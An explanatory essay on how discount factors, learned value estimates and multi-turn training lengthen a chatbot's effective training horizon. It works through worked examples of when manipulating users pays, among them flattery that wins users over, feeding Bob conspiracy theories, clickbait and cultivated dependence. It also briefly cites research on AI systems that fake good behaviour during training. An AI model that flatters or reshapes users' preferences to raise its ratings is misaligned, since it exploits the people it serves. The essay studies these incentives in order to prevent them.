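# How discounting, learned value estimates and multi-turn credit assignment lengthen an agent's training horizon

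## Myopic training and why the horizon matters

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm then makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Most chatbots go through some form of it, often with rewards based on human ratings. In *myopic training*, the algorithm reinforces each action only for its immediate reward. Safety researchers have proposed this for systems that deal with people, because it doesn't reward a system for changing what its users will later want or say. This protection depends on the training horizon, which is how far in the future a reward can come and still reinforce an action taken now. Several ordinary parts of reinforcement learning lengthen that horizon, sometimes without the designers noticing.

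### Reinforcement learning on a system that talks

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the basic vocabulary with a thermostat. The *state* is the temperature of the room. The *action* is to switch the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An untrained thermostat switches more or less at random. Over many rounds, training raises the probability of the actions that earned reward, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

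In a chatbot the state is the conversation so far, together with the user's frame of mind, which the system can only infer. The action is a complete reply. The reward may be a thumbs-up from the user, or a score from a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict which replies people prefer. A *turn* is one reply by the system together with the user's response to it. If $r_t$ is the reward in turn $t$, the *return* from that turn onwards is

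$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 1$, a reward ten turns away counts in full. With $\gamma = 0$, only the present turn counts.

Textbooks divide experience into episodes, such as one game of chess, and add up rewards within each. The *nominal episode* is the stretch of interaction over which the designers say they are optimising the system. For language models it is usually a single turn. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many methods treat prompts as independent of one another, so that the objective is just the expected reward of one response $y$ to one prompt $x$:

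$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \rho,\ y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\ r(x, y)$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi$ is the policy. Statisticians call this setup a contextual bandit. Lambert points out that implementations mostly set $\gamma$ to 1, but that factor applies to the words within one reply. Training is still myopic across turns because the next prompt comes from a dataset and does not depend on what the model has just written, so the reply cannot affect a later turn.

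The link returns once the same system trains on whole conversations, with real or simulated users who remember the previous answer.

### Why changing the user can pay

A recommender system that earns reward for predicting clicks can improve by getting better at predicting or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike observe in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). The designers wanted the first, but they specified a reward for accurate predictions that is the same either way.

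Human ratings have the same weakness, since one way to satisfy a preference is to alter it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training optimises the assistant for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health earns more reward during training than urging her to keep to her diet. The highest-reward policy is then to disregard her first request and support the habits she wanted to break, which leaves Alice really satisfied. The assistant needs no hostile aim to do this, because her preferences are part of the environment that its actions can change.

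One response would be to write a reward that penalises every objectionable way of influencing people. Krueger and colleagues consider this intractable in real settings and suggest working on the learner's incentives. A learner that gets no credit for future reward has nothing to gain from influence that only pays off later, whatever form the influence takes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put the change into a formula. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that chooses, in each state $s_i$,

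$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \Big( r(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + \mathbb{E} \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, \pi(s_j)) \Big)$$

and myopic optimisation deletes the sum, which is the same as setting $\gamma = 0$. The team, from Google DeepMind, also proves a result about incentives, using diagrams of which quantities causally affect which. An agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and every later reward. Under their myopic method it has none beyond the current step. The attraction for safety is that nobody has to recognise the manipulation in order to discourage it, whereas the usual remedy of spotting bad behaviour and correcting the reward works only on what the overseer can detect.

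### The flattering chatbot

Suppose a chatbot can answer plainly or with flattery, and its reward is the user's rating after each turn. Before any flattery, the user rates a plain answer 1.0. The user rates the first flattering answer 0.6, but it wins them over, and they rate every later answer in the conversation 1.5, whether plain or flattering.

| User | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
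| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Won over | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Flattery thus lowers the reward by 0.4 now and raises it by 0.5 on each later turn. Over $n$ turns without discounting, plain answers throughout earn $n$, while flattery in the first turn leads to a total of $0.6 + 1.5(n-1)$. In a one-turn conversation, plain answers score higher, 1.0 to 0.6. Flattery leads by 2.1 to 2.0 at two turns and by 14.1 to 10 at ten. The extra reward comes from a change in the person rating the answers, not from better answers.

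Suppose now that training counts the current turn alone, and let $p$ be the probability that the chatbot flatters an ordinary user. Its expected reward in that turn is

$$1.0\,(1-p) + 0.6\,p = 1 - 0.4\,p$$

which falls as $p$ rises, whatever value $p$ has. On average, then, every training step with an ordinary user pushes $p$ down, and the chatbot learns to answer plainly. With a user who has been won over, both answers earn 1.5 and there is no push in either direction. Early in training the chatbot will sometimes flatter by chance and collect 1.5 on the turns that follow. None of this reaches the flattering answer that produced it, because the algorithm credits each 1.5 to the answer given in its own turn.

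The figures are invented, but a similar structure appears elsewhere. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on commercial chatbots, describes models that predict users' reactions, such as whether they will give a thumbs-up. It found that these models gave too much weight to the user's satisfaction in earlier turns and too little to the quality of the last reply, much as the won-over user does. It also found that thumbs-up cluster at the ends of conversations, where flattery is common. The developers judged such signals unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning but kept them as additional scores for ranking candidate replies.

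*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyzes a similar trade-off mathematically. Its adviser can send either the most helpful answer or a flattering one that builds dependence. The flattering answer gets slightly less approval immediately but more later, from a more reliant user. With a discount factor of 0.95 and influence that builds up in small steps, the best policy never cultivates dependence in sessions capped at 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16, even though the user and the reward are the same.

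Myopic training protects the user here because flattery scores worse in the turn where it occurs. If an ordinary user rated it 1.2, the same training would reinforce it. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot cure this immediate sycophancy, in which a model picks the single reply that best matches what the user already believes. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which raises engagement immediately but reduces trust later. A longer horizon would count that loss of trust, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

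Sources differ on how often immediate ratings favour the worse answer. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that labels collected in single sessions reward agreement and validation in the moment, even at the expense of longer-term outcomes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports milder results. It used a language model to write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply could undermine the user's own judgment, then examined which replies a standard preference model favoured. The preference model sometimes chose the disempowering reply over an available alternative, but showed no strong preference either way.

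Some authors use "myopia" to describe a fault. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) calls it "alignment myopia" when developers attend to immediate preferences and neglect long-term consequences, and argues for longer horizons. That criticism is about what the ratings measure, while the case for myopic training is about which rewards an algorithm credits to which actions. One can hold both views, since an overseer may think about the distant future while the algorithm credits only the overseer's present score.

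### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

Training won't necessarily teach an agent to make a trade, even if the trade would improve its performance. Krueger and colleagues separate three conditions. An incentive for some behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is *hidden*. It is *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way.

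If performance means total ratings, the incentive is present for the flattering chatbot in every conversation of two or more turns. Myopic training hides the incentive without removing it, so a change to the algorithm can reveal it even when the users, the ratings and the stated objective stay the same. Krueger and colleagues showed this in deliberately simple test environments, where some supposedly myopic learners gave up immediate reward for later reward.

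The experiments use simple environments because an incentive can be revealed to a learner that still doesn't pursue it. If a chatbot never flatters users, the incentive to flatter may have been hidden from it, or it may have trained too briefly or be too weak a learner to discover how users respond. Good behaviour in a complicated setting doesn't show which explanation is correct, and a more capable model trained with the same algorithm might behave differently.

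Hiding an incentive is also weaker than forbidding a behaviour, because the chatbot may still persuade users by accident. It also gives the chatbot no reason to keep users' views fixed, which Krueger and colleagues consider an advantage because people ought to be able to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

### The episode designers name and the episode training rewards

The *effective horizon* is how far in the future a reward can come and still affect which action training reinforces now. *Horizon leakage* occurs when the effective horizon is longer than the nominal episode. If the designers of the flattering chatbot say they optimise each turn separately, but a rating in turn 4 raises the probability of flattery in turn 1, the horizon has leaked by three turns.

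Elsewhere in the literature, "effective horizon" often means the length implied by the discount factor, as in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026). In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), it measures how hard a problem is to solve by reinforcement learning. The broader definition is the useful one for influence on users, because later outcomes can still affect training when the discount factor is zero.

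*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power, distinguishes two kinds of episode. The "intuitive episode" is a natural-seeming unit of time, such as a game of chess or one interaction with a user, at the end of which the designers give reward. The "incentivized episode" is the period, starting from an action, that training actively punishes a model for failing to optimise. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, this period cannot exceed six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens afterwards. It may be far shorter, and it need not match the unit the designers chose.

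Carlsmith's example is an agent that each day can either take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Its designers treat each day as an episode. Carlsmith thinks, with some hesitation, that at least some algorithms would not reinforce giving, even though it earns more over the whole run. Such an algorithm compares the actions available on a given day and reinforces the one that earns more reward that day, but it does not reinforce the earlier actions that raised the day's reward. Likewise, the flattering chatbot does not learn to flatter, because the update compares two answers to the same user and ignores the history that shaped that user. Other algorithms do not isolate the effect of the current action as well. Carlsmith also warns against defining an episode carelessly. Treating the prediction of a single word as an episode would imply that language models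 are never under pressure to prepare for later words, although their usual architecture does create that pressure in training.

Both of his concepts describe the training process, but they may not describe the trained system. A model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes could still learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time, if pursuing that goal scored well enough in training. The forum essay *Open Problems with Myopia* distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition and argues that the first is not enough to produce the second. A short effective horizon therefore removes one source of pressure towards shaping users, but it doesn't rule out that a system acquired this aim in another way.

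### How later reward can reach an earlier action

In the flattering chatbot example, every route to horizon leakage lets some of the later gains of 0.5 count towards the first answer, until they outweigh the loss of 0.4.

- A discount factor above zero adds them to the first answer's return directly, at a reduced weight.
- A learned value function, also called a critic, estimates the return to be expected from a state. An algorithm that uses the estimate in place of rewards it has not observed can credit flattery with turns that lie beyond the end of the recording.
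- The advantage, which measures how much better an action did than expected and scales the training update, can combine rewards and value estimates from many later steps.
- Training on whole conversations may turn one overall score into credit for every reply, the first included.
- The immediate reward may itself contain a judgment about the future. Carlsmith describes rewarding a model at once for behaviour that an overseer expects to produce profit years later. He does not count this as a longer incentivised episode, since the update depends on a forecast and not on the profit itself.
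- An outer loop, which selects or adjusts whole learners by results gathered over many training steps, can favour a chatbot whose users are already won over, even if each single update looks at one turn. Correlations between one episode and the next can mislead a myopic learner in a similar way.

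## How the discount factor sets the horizon, and when changing the user pays

The discount factor $\gamma$ is the most direct way to make later ratings count toward an earlier reply. Flattery lowers the chatbot's reward by 0.4 at the start. How large $\gamma$ must be for later gains to outweigh that loss depends on the size of those gains and the length of the conversation.

### From a discount factor to a number of turns

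A reward $k$ turns ahead has the weight $\gamma^k$. Suppose a user gives a rating of 1 in every turn of a conversation that never ends. The return is then the sum of the weights:

$$S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots$$

Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives the same series without its first term, so $S - \gamma S = 1$ and

$$S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the endless stream of ratings is worth the same as ten ratings received at once, so practitioners speak of a horizon of ten steps. This horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is also the expected number of turns in a conversation that continues after each turn with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise stops. The undiscounted total of ratings in such a conversation has the same expected value as the discounted total in an endless one, so users leaving at random has the same effect on the expected total as discounting.

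The half-life of a reward is the delay at which its weight falls to one half. Solving $\gamma^h = 1/2$ gives $h = \ln 0.5 / \ln \gamma$, which is roughly $0.69/(1-\gamma)$ when $\gamma$ is close to 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the total weight. Since the share of weight beyond $H$ steps is $\gamma^H$, that number is $\ln \varepsilon / \ln \gamma$, rounded up.

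| $\gamma$ | Total weight $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Half-life in turns | Turns holding 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.76 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |

A "horizon of 100 turns" is therefore a loose description. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 37% of the weight lies beyond turn 100.

The length of a step determines what the figures mean in practice. OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2, acted about every 0.133 seconds. During one training run, OpenAI raised its discount factor from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to five minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a test in which the developers continued training an already skilled agent at several horizons. Its win rate rose with each longer horizon, up to the longest tried, 6 to 12 minutes, though by less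 each time. By 2019, large-scale training could already credit an action for rewards thousands of steps later.

Researchers who train language models over several turns sometimes use much smaller discount factors. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and refine programs for graphics processors. They credited each attempt with its own score plus the discounted scores of all later attempts, and compared discount factors of 0.4 and 0.8. The model trained on the sum with 0.4 improved most over eight attempts, so they used that setting for the final model. With a factor of 0.4, an attempt gets credit for 40% of the next attempt's score but only 6.4% of the score three attempts later.

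### Discounting as a goal and as a device

Designers may choose a discount factor because they care less about later reward, or because discounting is mathematically convenient. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, with bounded rewards, a $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the return finite even when a task never ends and gives standard methods strong convergence guarantees.

Often, though, $\gamma$ is used to reduce noise. A rating ten turns from now depends on the user's mood and on ten further replies as well as on the present one, so including it makes the present reply's effect harder to estimate. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) aimed to maximize the undiscounted total reward and used $\gamma$ only to reduce this noise, accepting some bias in return. When they trained a simulated two-legged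 robot to walk, the best results came with values between 0.99 and 0.995, which give a horizon of one to two seconds in episodes that could last twenty.

Later work supports the practice. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) reports that most practitioners judge their agents by undiscounted return, but that a discount factor below 1 always trained the value function best in its experiments. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for several learning methods, lowering $\gamma$ is equivalent to adding a regularisation term, a penalty that discourages fitting noise in the data. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that an agent planning with an estimated model can do better with a shorter horizon than the one its designers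 care about. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, found support for short horizons, especially when the agent cannot see the full state. A chatbot cannot see the full state because it can only infer what the user is thinking.

*POMRL* (2022) gives the two purposes separate names. The *evaluation* discount factor expresses what the designers want, and the *guidance* discount factor is the lower value that the agent plans with. The best guidance factor rises as the agent gets more data, because there is less noise to suppress. Suppose a company wants high ratings over whole conversations but trains at $\gamma = 0.4$ because its data are noisy. The low value happens to protect users from the agent's influence. With ten times the data, 0.9 may do better in tests, and users would then lose that protection even though nobody had changed the goal.

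It is safer to regard $\gamma$ as a rule for crediting individual actions than as a description of what the trained system maximises. Most discounted policy-gradient algorithms discount the rewards that follow each action but give late actions the same weight as early ones. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) recounts that the resulting update is not the gradient of any objective function, and treats it as a biased version of the undiscounted update, with a bias at most proportional to $1-\gamma$.

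### A smooth tail and a hard cut

Designers can also count the next $M$ rewards in full and ignore all later ones. With $M = 10$, the rewards have the same total weight as in an endless conversation discounted at $\gamma = 0.9$. But a reward twenty turns ahead has no weight under the cutoff, while discounting gives it a weight of 0.12, so a reward of 10 at that point still outweighs a loss of 1 now.

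A hard cut therefore fixes the effective horizon at $M$. Discounting only makes distant rewards less likely to matter, to a degree that depends on how large they can be, so it sets no fixed horizon.

However, the hard cut isn't always the more cautious choice, because it weights all rewards inside its window equally. A gain in the tenth turn has a weight of 1 under the cut and 0.39 under discounting.

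### The thresholds for flattery

Flattering an ordinary user costs the chatbot 0.4 in the first turn and gains 0.5 in each turn after it. With $m$ later turns, flattery earns more than plain answers if

$$0.5\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^m) > 0.4$$

so the sum in brackets has to exceed 0.8. With one later turn, $\gamma$ itself must exceed 0.8. With two, the condition is $\gamma + \gamma^2 > 0.8$, and the quadratic formula puts the threshold at about 0.525. Three later turns lower it to about 0.47. In an endless conversation the sum is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which exceeds 0.8 once $\gamma$ exceeds $4/9$, or about 0.444.

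Most of the drop comes from the first few later turns, because at such low values of $\gamma$ the rest hardly count. Limiting a conversation to three turns therefore does little to protect the user if training uses $\gamma = 0.9$, which is far above the threshold. Baronio and colleagues compared values of 0.4 and 0.8 for their programming task. In a long conversation here, training would clearly favour flattery at 0.8 but narrowly fail to favour it at 0.4.

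More generally, if influence costs $c$ now and gains $g$ in every later turn without end, it pays when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > \frac{c}{g}$$

The left side is 0.67 at $\gamma = 0.4$, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. At 0.99, a reply that lowers immediate approval by 0.4 still increases the discounted return if it raises each later rating by just over 0.004. A user would not notice a change that small, and an evaluator comparing a handful of conversations would probably miss it too. Noise may also keep the training algorithm from detecting such a small gain.

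### Rewards that depend on the user's state

The flattered user, with two rows of ratings, is a small example of what Carroll and colleagues call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process, the standard description of reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. Carroll and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how the person evaluates an action. The system's action can change $\theta$ as well as the outside world, and each value of $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

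Someone must then decide which version of the person does the rating. If each turn's rating comes from the person as they are in that turn, training over $H$ turns maximises what Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Recommender systems that add up clicks do approximately this, and so does the flattering chatbot.

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probability of any sequence of cognitive states, compared with a system that always does nothing. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. At $\gamma = 0.8$ with exactly one later turn, plain answers and flattery earn the same return, so there is no influence incentive.

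The definition needs inaction as a baseline, which is hard to specify for a system designed to talk. Plain answers are the obvious choice for the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as inaction in their example of a news recommender, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

Carroll and colleagues' definition also counts side effects. An objective that rewarded random behaviour would create an influence incentive if that behaviour happened to change people. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem about myopic training uses a narrower notion, in which an agent has an incentive to control something only if controlling it would raise the agent's reward. A myopic system can have no incentive to control a user's later state and still have an influence incentive under the broader definition, because the reply with the best immediate rating also changes the user.

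### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist for the next turn, and leaving him alone returns him to his natural state.

| Bob's state | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Leaving Bob alone for $H$ turns yields a total reward of $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories every turn yields $-100$ in the first turn and $100$ in each later one, for a total of $100H - 200$. Inaction is better over two turns (20 versus 0), but influence is better over three (100 versus 30). In an endless interaction with discounting, influence yields the higher return under the same ratings once $\gamma$ exceeds 0.55. Bob's strong initial objection delays the incentive by only a couple of turns because his later enthusiasm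 is just as strong.

Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI fitness trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants to get them even when she is tired. Many people would approve of this influence but object to what happens to Bob. Because the mathematics is the same in both cases, no choice of horizon can allow one and prevent the other, and training that counts only a single turn influences neither Diana nor Bob.

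Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person opposes in every state. In another example, the person's original self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, while the influenced self gives 25 and 20. Although both selves prefer inaction by the same margin, the best policy influences the person in every turn but the last, because the influenced self gives higher numbers. The same could happen with star ratings if a system learned to turn harsh raters into generous ones.

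### What a longer horizon changes

Some earlier authors recommended myopic systems to avoid influence, while others gave examples of influence by one-step systems or suggested that longer horizons would remove certain kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by pointing out that the horizon has three separate effects.

Training only in short episodes limits what influence is possible. If changing someone's mind takes twenty turns, a chatbot trained only in ten-turn episodes cannot complete the change during training. Lowering $\gamma$ doesn't have this effect, because in a long conversation the chatbot can still bring about a slow change by accident. Discounting only reduces the credit it receives for that change.

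The horizon also determines whether influencing the user increases the agent's total reward. In Bob's case and in flattery, one action is enough to change the user, so the result depends only on whether enough turns remain to recover the reward lost by taking it.

Finally, with a longer horizon, the total reward also reflects the delayed harm from influencing users, such as the loss of trust caused by clickbait. In the version by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender that looks one step ahead gives a trusting reader clickbait, while one that looks two or more steps ahead at every turn gives news.

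### Why influence wins over long enough horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove the second of these effects, recovery of the initial loss, for a restricted class of problems with finitely many states and actions, where the outcome of each action is certain. The person has two possible reward functions, a natural one at the start and an influenced one. The system can switch the person to the influenced function by taking a particular action in some state it can reach, and the person can never switch back.

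Let $\bar r$ be the average real-time reward per turn over an endless run. The theorem's condition is

$$\bar r_{\text{after influence}} - \max \bar r_{\text{never influencing}} > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a positive number. The first term is the average under some policy that starts just after the influence, and the second is the best average available to any policy that never influences the person. If the condition holds, maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

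The proof builds a policy that goes to the state where influence is possible, takes the influencing action, and then earns the higher average reward forever. Getting there takes a fixed number of turns, so the policy loses at most a fixed amount of reward $C$ along the way. It then gains about $\epsilon$ per turn, so its lead after $h$ turns is roughly $\epsilon h - C$, which eventually becomes positive and stays positive. Because there are only finitely many non-influencing policies, a single horizon is long enough to beat them all.

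For the flattering chatbot the averages are 1.5 and 1.0, and two turns are enough. In general, the theorem doesn't specify how many turns count as "sufficiently long". It also concerns undiscounted sums. At $\gamma = 0.4$ the chatbot meets the theorem's condition, but flattery doesn't increase the discounted return, however long the conversation. The result holds again as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the later gain grows like $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ while the earlier loss stays bounded.

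Real people forget, recover and change their minds again, which the theorem's conditions exclude. But those conditions are sufficient, not necessary. Bob returns to his natural state whenever the system isn't influencing him, so the theorem doesn't cover his case, yet influencing him still increases the system's return.

### Influence that pays only at middling horizons

If influence brings gains first and losses later, it can become worthwhile as the horizon grows, then stop being worthwhile as the horizon grows further. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a system chooses once, at the start, between inaction and influence. Inaction earns 1 per turn. Influence earns −10 in each of the first two turns, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative.

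| Horizon in turns | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 24 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 turns. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 and found both safe would be wrong to conclude that 10 is safe too.

Under discounting, the same rewards don't make influence worthwhile at any value of $\gamma$ if the decline never ends. A discount factor high enough to give the gains sufficient weight also gives too much weight to the long decline that follows, whereas a hard cut at ten turns removes the decline completely. With other rewards, raising $\gamma$ can produce the same rise and fall. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of two branches yields rewards of 0, 50 and −50, for a return of $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. The agent takes that branch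 at intermediate values of $\gamma$ and avoids it when $\gamma$ is very small or very large.

Influence may keep switching between optimal and suboptimal as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues give a case in which influence earns 1 in every turn, while the alternative earns almost nothing at first and then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is then optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. They regard such cases as contrived, and expect many real kinds of influence to be impossible at short horizons, then possible but suboptimal, and optimal from some point on. If they are right, shortening the horizon usually helps, but one can't be sure without knowing the kind of influence.

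### Episode length and planning depth

A "horizon of $H$ turns" can mean two things, which lead to different behaviour. It can be the length of the episode, so that in turn 8 of a ten-turn episode only turns 8, 9 and 10 still count. Or it can be a planning depth, where the system looks $H$ turns ahead at every turn, so the end of the horizon always stays the same distance away.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can stay where it is for a steady reward or leave for a larger, one-time reward. In an episode of $H$ turns, the best policy is to stay until the last turn and then leave. An agent with a planning depth of two or more always stays, because at every turn it looks ahead to further steady rewards.

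The clickbait recommender behaves in the same way. Over a fixed episode, it serves news until the final turn and then serves clickbait, because the reader's disillusionment comes too late to reduce the total reward. With a planning depth of two, it never serves clickbait to a trusting reader. The pattern is reversed for flattery. Without discounting, a chatbot in a ten-turn episode gains by flattering an ordinary user in any turn except the tenth, which has no later ratings to raise. A chatbot with a planning depth of two has reason to flatter even in the tenth turn.

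What a "ten-turn horizon" means depends on how training adds up the rewards. If training sums ratings to the end of a recorded conversation, the horizon shrinks as the conversation goes on. If it sums over a moving window, or discounts rewards in a conversation with no fixed end, the horizon stays the same length at every turn. A developer who reports a ten-turn horizon without saying which kind it is leaves open how the system will treat users in their last few turns.

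### Why no single horizon removes every incentive

Suppose some users respond to flattery as before, and others respond to sensational answers. The second group rates the first sensational answer 1.2 instead of 1.0, then loses trust and rates every later answer 0.8. In an endless conversation, sensationalism gains 0.2 at once and loses $0.2\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ later, so it increases the agent's return whenever $\gamma$ is below 0.5. Flattery does so whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.444. At least one of the two therefore increases the return at every discount factor, and both do between 0.444 and 0.5.

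Carroll and colleagues describe the same difficulty in recommender systems. A company might lengthen the horizon to eliminate clickbait and thereby reward the system for cultivating addiction, which takes longer to establish and longer to yield reward. Each kind of influence has its own thresholds, so a developer who adjusts the horizon to prevent a known kind may introduce one that nobody is looking for.

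When the user gives the rating can matter as much as the horizon. If Bob rates the system's action after it has changed him, showing him a conspiracy theory earns a reward of 100 and leaving him alone earns 10, so influencing him yields more reward even within a single turn. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual training of chatbots on human feedback, where people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. What the reward measures also matters. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a one-step learner repeatedly retrained on long-term metrics arrives at the same policy as full reinforcement learning.

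## Value estimates that carry reward past the end of an episode

The discount factor sets the weight of later rewards, but every recorded conversation ends at some point. Many algorithms use a learned value function, or *critic*, to estimate the rewards that would come after that point, so the effective horizon can extend far beyond the last recorded turn.

### Learning a value from the next value

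The critic's estimate for a state $s$, written $V(s)$, assumes that the system keeps following its current policy. The simplest way to train the critic is to wait until the episode ends, add up the rewards that followed $s$, and move $V(s)$ towards that total. This is Monte Carlo estimation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts it with temporal-difference learning, which doesn't have to wait. After a single turn with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the algorithm forms a target

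$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

and moves the old estimate part of the way towards it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,y - V(s)\,]$$

The step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The reward $r$ is observed, but $V(s')$ is the critic's estimate of the rewards that come later. Using a value estimate in place of unobserved rewards is called *bootstrapping*.

These updates spread reward backwards. Suppose a user gives no rating in the first two turns of a conversation, gives a 1 in the third, and leaves. All estimates start at 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, and the algorithm updates them in the order of the turns. After the first such conversation, only the estimate for the third turn has changed, to 1. In the second conversation, the target for the second turn is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In the third conversation, the target for the first turn is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The rating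 now affects the estimate for a turn two steps earlier, although each update uses the estimate for only the next turn.

### The last turn of a recording

The target for the last reply in a recorded conversation depends on the value of the state that follows it. If the episode *terminates*, meaning no further reward is possible, that state is worth 0 and the target is just the reward $r$. If the episode is *truncated*, meaning the recording stops but more reward could have followed, the target keeps the term $\gamma V(s')$, the discounted estimate of that state's value.

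For the flattering chatbot, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the critic value an ordinary user at 10 and a won-over user at 15. These are the discounted totals of ratings of 1.0 and 1.5 that never stop. The targets for the last turn with an ordinary user are then:

| How training treats the end | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Truncation | 1.0 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.0 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.1 |

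Both rows use the same ratings. The plain answer leads by 0.4 when the last turn is treated as a termination, but flattery leads by 4.1 when it is treated as a truncation. If the designers' nominal episode is a single turn, every turn is a last turn, and treating each one as truncated trains the chatbot for an endless conversation.

The value of 10 assumes that the chatbot keeps answering plainly. Once it flatters every ordinary user, the value of an ordinary user rises to 14.1, because the chatbot will win them over in the next turn anyway. The target for a plain answer is then $1.0 + 0.9 \times 14.1 = 13.69$. The target for flattery is still higher, but only by 0.41, because a plain answer only delays the gain by one turn.

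### How a critic reaches 15 from one-turn recordings

No recording has to be long for the critic to arrive at these numbers. Suppose each one covers a single turn and the user's state just after it, and some begin with a user who is already won over. That user gives 1.5 and stays won over, so $s$ and $s'$ are the same state. With $\alpha = 1$ the update is

$$V \leftarrow 1.5 + 0.9\,V$$

The estimate starts at 0 and rises to 1.5, 2.85 and about 4.07 over the first three updates. After $k$ updates it is $15\,(1 - 0.9^k)$, which is 9.8 after ten updates and within 1% of 15 after 44. With a step size of 0.1, the same accuracy takes 459 updates. The number of updates and the discount factor limit how far ahead the critic can account for reward, but the length of the recordings does not.

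The critic can change the chatbot's behaviour even when its estimates are inaccurate. After one full-size update for each kind of user, its estimate is 1.5 for a won-over user and 1.0 for an ordinary one. The last-turn targets under truncation are then 1.95 for flattery and 1.90 for a plain answer, so flattery already has the higher target.

### Short training episodes and lasting behaviour

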